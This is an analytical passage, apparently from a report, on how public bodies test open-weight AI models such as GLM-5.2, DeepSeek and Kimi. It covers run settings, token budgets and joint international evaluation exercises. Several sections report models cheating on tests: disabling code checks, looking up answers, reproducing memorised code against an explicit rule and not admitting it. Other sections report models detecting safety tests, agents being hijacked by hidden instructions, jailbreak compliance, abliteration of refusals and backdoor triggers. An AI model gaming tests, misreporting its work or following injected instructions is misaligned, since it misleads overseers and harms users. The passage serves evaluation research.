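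The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not from the additional duties for systemic risk, which include evaluating the model and reporting incidents. CSIS's *DeepSeek* explains that these duties apply to any model trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). A fixed threshold may miss capable models, since the company DeepSeek showed that a developer could reach leading performance with less computing. But the office can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of what it can do, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

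The access right matters less for an open-weight model, because the office can download the weights like anyone else. It is more useful for obtaining what the developer has kept private, such as the training code, or for accessing a model before its weights are released. The preliminary request for information makes a quick evaluation difficult, though an alert from the panel could provide a second route. The Next Web noted in July 2026 that open weights complicate enforcement, using Kimi K3 as its example.

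The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate developers, order corrections or fine them until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Shortly before that date, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and AI experts urged the AI Office in an open letter to use its powers as soon as concerns arose. The office had been closely monitoring at least one open-weight developer, DeepSeek, according to an internal document cited in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. The monitoring covered government surveillance, military uses and misuse by criminals. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an Article 92 evaluation of any open-weight model. The office could also have downloaded K3 or GLM-5.3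 and tested it without invoking that article, and the public would not necessarily know.

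## How a downloaded model is run and scored

The score that a public body publishes for an open-weight model depends partly on how the body ran the model. CAISI explained its choices for one such test in an appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). That test shows the steps between downloading a model and scoring it, and where the score can go wrong.

### Setting up the model

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and put them on cloud servers it controlled. It then had to choose the numerical precision, meaning how exactly the computer stores each weight. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion weights, according to *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, for which the security firm Irregular ran the model itself. In the FP16 format, each weight takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so the model needs about 1,500 gigabytes of memory. FP8 rounds each weight to 8 bits, which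 halves the memory needed but may make the model slightly worse. The H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can hold the FP8 version but not the FP16 one.

CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. It also used the settings that Z.ai recommended, including the amount of text the model can take in at once and the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. CAISI let the model reason for as long as Z.ai's settings allow.

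The requested answer format also affects a model's score. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai to request an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. On one of these tests, OTIS-AIME 2025, all five models compared scored between 97% and 100%, so GLM-5.2 would have dropped from the middle of the group to the bottom without Z.ai's prompt.

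To catch mistakes in the setup, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics problems in AIME 2026. It reproduced Z.ai's results, which also suggests that rounding the weights did little harm. But both tests consist of short-answer questions, so they would probably not reveal a fault in how the model uses tools, such as the one that kept GLM-5.3 from submitting its work when Japan's institute first ran it.

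CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using Z.ai's paid service, which would have saved it most of this work, or another company's hosted copy. It warned that tests on hosted services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. A host can filter requests, add instructions that the user doesn't see, or change the model without notice. By running the weights itself, CAISI also avoids showing its private test questions to a developer who might train on them.

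Differences in test settings can make it hard to compare a hosted model with a downloaded one. Ajay Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026) tested K3 through Moonshot's own service, with a filter active, and ran the official weights on another company's servers without one. But the model reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service and not on the other servers, so any difference in the results could come from the reasoning rather than the filter.

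### Tools and budgets

Breaking into a practice server takes a model many steps and some tools, whereas it can answer a science question in a single response. For tasks with many steps, CAISI used a standard scaffold, the ReAct agent included in the open-source testing software Inspect. In this scaffold, the model reasons about what to do next before each use of a tool. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a similar set-up for cyber tasks, in which the model worked on an isolated Linux computer. The model could run commands and Python code, use two reverse-engineering programs, and submit an answer.

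Testers set a limit on each run, usually counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A plain count would be misleading because the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so most of what the model reads is text it has read before. CAISI therefore weights the tokens. Those the model writes count in full, each distinct piece of input counts once at 23%, and all input, including repetitions, counts at another 2%.

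The table shows this for two invented runs. The 200-step run has twice as much output and distinct input as the 100-step run. But its total input is four times as large, because it has twice as many steps and the conversation at each step is on average twice as long.

| | Weight | Tokens in 100 steps | Counted as | Tokens in 200 steps | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
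| Unique input | 23% | 200,000 | 46,000 | 400,000 | 92,000 |
| Total input | 2% | 10,000,000 | 200,000 | 40,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Weighted tokens | | | 346,000 | | 1,092,000 |

CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens per task on its hacking challenges and on PortBench, a programming test. It allowed 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs to fix. The 100-step run fits within both budgets, but the 200-step run would reach even the 1 million limit before it finished.

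The token weights seem to approximate what developers charge, but prices vary between models, so the same budget in weighted tokens can cost different amounts in dollars. At the prices CAISI lists, and assuming all repeated input gets the developers' discount, the 200-step run would cost about $2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $4.20 with the American model GPT-5.4 mini.

Any token limit lowers scores. When UK AISI raised its limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, counting all tokens equally, results on software tasks improved by about 25%. Models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of its cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. AISI says it still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold for its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare models.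 The comparison seems to hold at a higher limit, since GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed-weight models when UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks.

Developers often test under other conditions. For ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a version of the ReAct scaffold and allowed 300 messages per task. Z.ai later allowed GLM-5.3 the same number of rounds but used a different scaffold, Claude Code. According to the *GLM-5.3* page, Z.ai also combined everything the model had achieved on a task across three "revisions", which can never give a lower score than averaging the results. Such differences help explain why even institutes that run the same test can disagree.

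Testers also differ in how much effort they put into drawing out a model's abilities. The American non-profit METR spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each of the DeepSeek and Qwen models it evaluated in 2025, less than for some earlier models, and acknowledged that other scaffolds might work much better. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a cyber task, but complied when asked again a few times. Counting each refusal as a failure would have understated what an attacker can do with the model.

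### Comparing open-weight and closed-weight models

When CAISI measured capabilities, it ran Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards. This makes the comparison of ability fair, because even a skilled model scores zero on a hacking task that its filter blocks. But the public cannot use these unfiltered versions, while anyone can download GLM-5.2 as tested. An attacker would therefore get less out of Opus 4.8 than its score suggests, so the practical gap between the two models is smaller for an attacker than the gap in their scores.

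CAISI left the model-level safeguards in place on every model. The results could therefore understate what a determined attacker could do with GLM-5.2 after removing its safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which alters the weights to suppress refusals. Leaving the safeguards in place probably made little difference on ExploitBench, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

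To test safeguards, CAISI ran the closed-weight models with their filters on, as the public gets them. It added no filters to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, because someone running them on a private server would have none either. This is a realistic comparison of what users face, but a poor guide to how well each developer trained its model to refuse, since the closed-weight models' results also depend on their filters.

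### Contamination and PortBench

CAISI compared GLM-5.2's capabilities with those of other models on nine benchmarks. Eight are public, so their questions or answers could be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. The ninth, PortBench, is a held-out benchmark that CAISI built. The model has to rewrite a small command-line program in another programming language, for example by turning a Python program that counts the words in a file into a Rust program that does the same. CAISI then runs the new version on test cases that the model has not seen, and the score is the highest percentage that it passes.

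PortBench separates the models much more than SWE-bench Verified does:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

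The table doesn't prove that the Chinese models had memorised the public test, because GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, drops just as far, and Opus 4.8 loses 26 points. PortBench may be harder than the public test, or it may test a different skill. Its scores are good evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar work, but they don't explain why the same model does better on public tests.

PortBench is also only partly private, because CAISI has to send the benchmark's tasks to cloud services to test closed-weight models. It can run open-weight models on its own servers without revealing the tasks to anyone.

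A tester with a political interest in the result could also mislead by choosing tests on which a rival does badly. CAISI guarded against this in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by committing to a list of benchmarks in advance. It also gave all the models the same scaffolds and the same weighted token budgets before combining their scores.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In June 2026 the Singapore laboratory Neo Research reported that Chinese models had become much better at detecting tests within a few months, starting from almost zero. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), the laboratory's founders ran a test developed by Anthropic on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The test checks whether a model does something harmful when, in a fictional situation, someone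 threatens its goals or plans to shut it down.

Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and GLM 5.1 scored 39% for recognising that they were being tested, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%, according to a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80%, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models.

The press accounts differ on what the percentages mean. The Next Web describes them as the share of cases in which a model recognised the test and adjusted its answers, whereas Chow describes only the ability to recognise a test. A model can recognise that a story is made up and still answer as it otherwise would. If models do adjust their behaviour, a good result on a safety test is weak evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use. Neo Research's test concerns harmful behaviour, so it is not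 evidence that models hide their skills when tested on hacking or writing software.

### Models that cheat

In 2025, CAISI's Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman looked for cheating in the centre's own transcripts. There were too many for people to read, so CAISI had other language models search them using a list of known tricks, as *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes. Some models had looked up solutions on the internet, and some had switched off the checks meant to catch faulty code. In at least 4.8% of attempts on one cyber benchmark, models crashed the target server by flooding it instead of exploiting the flaw they were supposed to find. On the two other benchmarks with reported figures, each kind of cheating occurred in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of attempts.

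More capable models may cheat more, but the evidence is mixed. CAISI describes a study in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more often. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear link between capability and cheating in AISI's own cyber tests, although every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time.

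In October 2026 Irregular published an unusually detailed account of how an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, gets its answers. It tested the model on thirteen simulated cyberattacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed-weight GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

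Irregular also planted security flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Because the original code is widely available online, a model may remember it and notice what has changed without working out why the change is dangerous. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of those runs it gave the model an early clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many successes depended on memory. Cutting off internet access would not have stopped the model from using memorised code, because the code was already in its weights.

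The model had broken no rule up to this point. Irregular then ran separate tests in which it explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Press accounts of the report don't say how often this happened. The three completed attacks came from a different test, so the rule-breaking does not undermine them.

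Hamin and Edelman advise testers to put clear rules in the task prompt and to review transcripts for cheating. The review matters more than the rules, because GLM-5.3 broke a clear rule. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability results, and says that this slows it down. Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated, because the models in UK AISI's tests did not consistently admit it.

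## The joint test of Llama 3.1 405B and the international exercises that followed

Two governments could test the same model and disagree about what it can do if scores depend on how each one runs it. Members of the International Network studied this problem in three joint exercises between October 2024 and July 2025. In the first, the US, UK and Singapore institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems. Singapore's score was more than six points below the American one until the teams compared their code.

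### The pilot

An open-weight model suited this exercise because all three institutes could run exactly the same weights, whereas a closed-weight model might have changed between their runs. The institutes still had to choose a numerical precision and a host, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* lists both among the small choices that can change a result.

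The three teams met weekly in October and November 2024 and wrote down their settings. They used two testing tools, UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, partly to find out how well the tools could work together. They chose three public benchmarks:

- GSM8K consists of mathematics word problems at primary school level.
- SQuAD2.0 asks questions about short passages. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, which shows whether the model makes one up.
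- MMMLU tests general knowledge in fourteen languages.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

For GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When they reviewed the transcripts together, they traced the differences to how the software picks the final answer out of the model's text (answer parsing) and to the limit on the text's length.

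If the right answer is 36 and the model ends with "so she has 36 eggs, or 3 dozen", a program that takes the last number in the text will record 3 and mark the answer wrong. If the length limit cuts the model off mid-reasoning, the program will find an intermediate number or nothing. Either way, the model loses a mark on a problem it can solve. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so if Singapore used all of them, the corrections turned about 83 wrong answers into right ones.

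Such faults nearly always lower a score, because a wrongly extracted number is rarely the right one. They are also large enough to matter, since six points is the whole gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's 2026 evaluation. After the corrections, the UK's GSM8K score was still 1.6 points below the US score. That could be chance, but the UK had also used different worked examples from the other two.

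The SQuAD2.0 scores differed for another reason, related to how F1 is calculated. The scoring program compares the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the model gave. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. If the reference is "March 1932" and the model writes "It opened in March 1932", two of its five words match. Precision is 0.4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.57, although the answer is correct. The program averages these scores over all the questions. On a question with no answer, the model scores 1 for declining to answer and 0 for anything else.

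An instruction to reply with the shortest possible phrase would raise that 0.57 to 1 without making the model any better at reading. The US team had spent extra time improving its prompt for this benchmark and scored more than nine points above the UK team. Neither team made a mistake. The UK score is closer to what a casual user would get, while the US score is closer to what the model can do for someone who puts in more effort. When the ability being tested is dangerous, a score like the US one is more useful because attackers will also put in that effort.

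Only the US ran MMMLU. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the US team gave its worked examples in English even when the question was in another language, which may have widened the gap.

The three governments' institutes ran the pilot to learn how to test together, and its results are not evidence that Llama 3.1 405B is safe. The institutes accepted GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 for this purpose while acknowledging that both were probably saturated, meaning that leading models already scored too high for the tests to separate them.

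### Safety in ten languages

The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. It used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. The Network presented first results in Paris in February 2025 and published the full report that June. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) later reissued it as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

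The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. They translated these, in some cases only in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A third language model then judged whether each response was acceptable. People who knew the language also graded the responses, and their grade counted when it differed from the model's.

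On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. The rate in other languages was usually slightly lower than in English but stayed within about 10 to 15 points of it. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time. Unexpectedly, the rate for privacy was lower in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

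The automated judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the tested model opened with a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge passed the response because of the warning. In one French test, the model was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge passed this reply as safe.

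The disagreement rates make the judge look better than it was, because they were low only because most responses were acceptable. Human graders found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese responses unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them. They found 30 of the other model's 400 unacceptable, and the judge caught 11. It never flagged a response that the humans had accepted. Japan's institute thought this promising for a screening tool, which seems generous to me, because the judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable responses. A government that relied on such a judge could trust its flags but would still have to check every response it passed.

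A model can also appear safe because it has a poor command of a language. Some of the Telugu responses were so hard to read that graders could mark them as safe. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. These safety scores could get worse as the models' command of the languages improves.

The UK also tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks from the public benchmark Cybench and a private French benchmark. With ten attempts at each task, this came to 800 runs on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for either, and it warns against taking the exercise as a judgement on whether any model is unsafe or fit for release. The institutes saved time by agreeing on their hacking prompts before they started, which they had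 not done in the pilot.

### Agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, and the Network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver on July 17, 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describes the exercise in detail. It does not list the US as a participant, although the US had helped lead the pilot and the hacking tests used CAISI's version of Cybench.

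Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested a large closed-weight model, Model A, and a smaller open-weight one, Model B, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents used simulated tools, so their actions had no real consequences. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, as in agent hijacking. A third group was easy to mishandle, such as a request to post a file of tweets, one of which contained a password.

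Human graders passed Model A on about 46% of tasks and Model B on about 23%. These rates are far below those for the chat models in the second exercise, but a failure didn't always mean that the agent had done harm. An agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or, in some cases, because it couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore combines harmful behavior with incompetence, and reporting them separately would be more informative.

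Model B resisted malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that graded the Farsi results attributed this to the model's trouble following the instructions at all, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. Anyone can improve an open-weight model's Farsi through further training.

Automated judges were worse at grading agents than chat. One judge's grades differed from the human graders' on about 23% of tasks and the other's on about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Some errors were failures of logic, as when one judge's output said that an agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

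In the hacking tests, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench's 40 professional-level tasks and on 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 10% of Cybench and 68% of Intercode, and Model F about 8% and 57%. The institutes then changed one setting at a time, and most changes made little difference. When they took away the tool for running Python, for example, the models ran Python from the command line instead.

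Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million also produced almost no extra successes. Model E had reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself. The finding that a higher limit barely helps has not held for stronger models in UK AISI's later tests.

Repeating the attempts mattered more. On about half of the Intercode tasks, the same model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt at any of them could have been misleading. The uncertainty in the overall success rate stopped shrinking after about five attempts.

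The transcripts also showed faults in the tests themselves. One Intercode prompt gave a file's name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the test computer could not download a file that staff could open in an ordinary browser, and both models failed every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. Many of these tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults didn't cause every failure, but the scores probably understate both models' abilities.

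The report on the exercise contains an error. In the detailed results, Model E did worse as the temperature rose, while Model F hardly changed. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI repeated the swapped version in its summary. The detailed data make it fairly clear that Model E was the one that did worse. But the institutes withheld the models' names, so an outsider can't simply rerun the test to check.

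### From joint tests to written guidance

The Network does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise by early December 2026, and has turned to recording what its members agree on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points of agreement. For example, evaluators should state their purpose before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and give the uncertainty in their results. The members did not agree on how far to standardise reports, or on how much to publish when a detailed method might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. AISI reports that Canada's institute has since argued for openness about methods in general, but for withholding sensitive material such as test questions on biological weapons.

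The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, published its fuller guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. Much of it deals with problems from the exercises. It recommends that evaluators keep complete logs, record the exact model version, host and settings, and check automated judges against human graders on a sample of responses. It also recommends comparing early results with the developer's own scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and investigating any large difference. This check is meant to catch results like Singapore's first GSM8K score.

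NAAIMES suggests dividing each benchmark so that evaluators don't tune their prompts on the same questions they report scores for. Evaluators would look at two to five questions by hand, use 70–80% for tuning and save the remaining 20–30% for the final score. This works for GSM8K, where 20% is more than 260 problems. But benchmarks for dangerous abilities tend to be small, and on Cybench the split would leave only 8 to 12 tasks, too few for a reliable score. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and for hacking it would probably be better to tune on a different benchmark.

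The guidance also leaves out most of what a government would want to know about a new open-weight model. It does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. AISI says the members will give particular attention to agents next.

The exercises have been most useful for monitoring open-weight models as a way to check the testers' own work. The pilot exposed a six-point error that Singapore might not have found alone, and shared software made it easier for the institutes to read one another's logs.

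The exercises have revealed much less about the models themselves. Their hacking results come from two unnamed models, so nobody can use them to decide which model to worry about. Withholding the names also makes little sense for open-weight models, because the weights and the second exercise's prompts are public, and anyone with enough computing power could rerun the tests and work out which model did worse. The institutes may have wanted to avoid ranking companies, some of them based in member countries, but withholding the names also kept useful warnings from the people running the models.

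The UK and US test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 has since shown that two members can quickly produce a joint finding about a named model.

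## The first US assessments of DeepSeek and Kimi models

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published its first large assessment of named open-weight models. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. It was the most comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models up to that point, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

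On August 1, before CAISI's assessment, a group of senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about claims by US officials that DeepSeek supported China's military and shared user information with the state's surveillance apparatus (Office of Senator Young, 2025). The assessment doesn't settle those claims. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines and did not use the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore describe the files that anyone can download.

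### Capability

Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on eight of them. The figures come from CAISI's December 2025 report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested with the same methods. CVE-Bench and Cybench test hacking, SWE-bench Verified tests programming, the next three test knowledge, and the last two are mathematics contests.

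| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
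| GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

NIST wrote that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1 in programming and hacking. This percentage is based on the ratio of the two scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a difference of 12 percentage points, or 22% more tasks. On the two hacking benchmarks, the best American model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* wrongly reported a general American lead of 20 to 80%, although the lead on MMLU-Pro was 1.2 points.

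GPT-5's Cybench score may be slightly too high. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's transcripts for cheating and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench task by finding the answer online, and no such cases for R1 or R1-0528. But Cybench has 40 tasks, so the three cases could have raised GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 percentage points, and it would still be far ahead without them.

The American lead came from the closed-weight models. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the one American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of the eight benchmarks in the table, losing only on hacking. It also beat Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics contests. DeepSeek's scores on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified more than doubled between R1 in January and V3.1 in August.

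### Cost

To compare costs, CAISI chose GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, as an American model that performed about as well as V3.1. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average across the 13 performance benchmarks. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but the correct figure is about 54%, because a job that costs a dollar with V3.1 would cost 65 cents with GPT-5-mini.

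Comparing the cost of DeepSeek's best model with that of OpenAI's second-best is reasonable for a buyer who cares only about getting the work done. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't show that American models in general were cheaper. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI acknowledged the costs were not directly comparable. An organisation that runs V3.1 on servers it already owns would also have quite different costs.

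The finding was out of date by May 2026, when CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American comparison model on five of seven benchmarks.

### Hijacking and jailbreaks

CAISI tested agent hijacking with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes CAISI's earlier extension of this test. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow hidden instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, some of the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or handed over the user's login details.

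Absolute rates matter more than ratios to someone choosing a model, because a ratio of 12 could describe a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. In one set of tests, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review. V3.1 was less secure than R1-0528, although it was newer and mostly more capable.

The low rates for American models probably understate the risk, because attackers invent new methods and tailor them to a particular model, while benchmarks usually repeat known ones. In a later public contest, which CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks developed against the more robust models often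 worked on the weaker ones, but attacks developed against the weaker models seldom worked on the more robust ones. DeepSeek's users would therefore be exposed to attacks developed for other models as well as those developed for DeepSeek.

The company deploying an agent can considerably reduce the risk from hijacking without retraining the model. For example, it can let the agent read email but not send it, so that a hijacked agent cannot send phishing emails. It can also require a person to approve payments and downloads. These measures make the agent less useful, which is a drawback of choosing a model that is easy to hijack.

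CAISI tested the models with overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. System-level filters may have lowered the rates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.

The importance of the 94% figure depends on who is using the model. If a bank builds a customer chatbot on R1-0528, customers could trick it into writing something harmful under the bank's name. The bank can reduce this risk with a guard model, a second AI model that checks each request and response and blocks the harmful ones. A criminal running R1-0528 at home won't install a guard model. But the criminal could also train the refusals out of a more resistant open-weight model, so a better score on this test would have given the public only modest protection.

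### DeepSeek's weights and DeepSeek's service

Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored AI models, attacked the assessment in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He mainly complained that it blurred the difference between DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to servers in China, and copies of the model that other companies host or people run on private computers. A private copy sends no data to anyone, and Hartford invited readers to check this by watching their own network traffic.

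The distinction is correct, and much of the public discussion ignored it. But none of the six key findings in NIST's summary is about DeepSeek collecting data. In the hijacking test, the stolen login details went to a simulated outside attacker, though a hasty reader could easily have thought they went to DeepSeek.

Hartford's network test also doesn't detect agent hijacking, the danger that CAISI measured. A model running on a private computer doesn't contact anyone by itself. But once its owner connects it to an email account, an outsider can send it a message with hidden instructions, which may cause it to send out the owner's files. Running the weights locally protects the owner from DeepSeek's data collection but doesn't prevent hijacking.

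The administration had told CAISI to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems. Hartford wrote that CAISI had shown no evidence of backdoors or malicious code in the weights, and NIST's summary reports none. This doesn't prove that the weights have no backdoors, because a backdoor is a trained behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and testers who never use the trigger won't see it.

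CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The rise started from a low base, because R1 came out that month. People who download the weights can also keep their data away from DeepSeek, so the increase is evidence that more people were exposed to the models' weaknesses, but not that more data was going to China. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, points out that the practical advantages of an open model can outweigh a small deficit in performance. That would explain why a model that CAISI ranked behind its rivals kept spreading.

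### The dispute over fairness

Hartford called the assessment "a political hit piece disguised as science". Some of his objections are weak. He wrote that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss, an open model that he called "hilariously easy to jailbreak" in the same essay. He also wanted a comparison with GPT-3 from 2020. That might show how fast developers can improve safeguards, but nobody choosing a model in 2025 was considering GPT-3.

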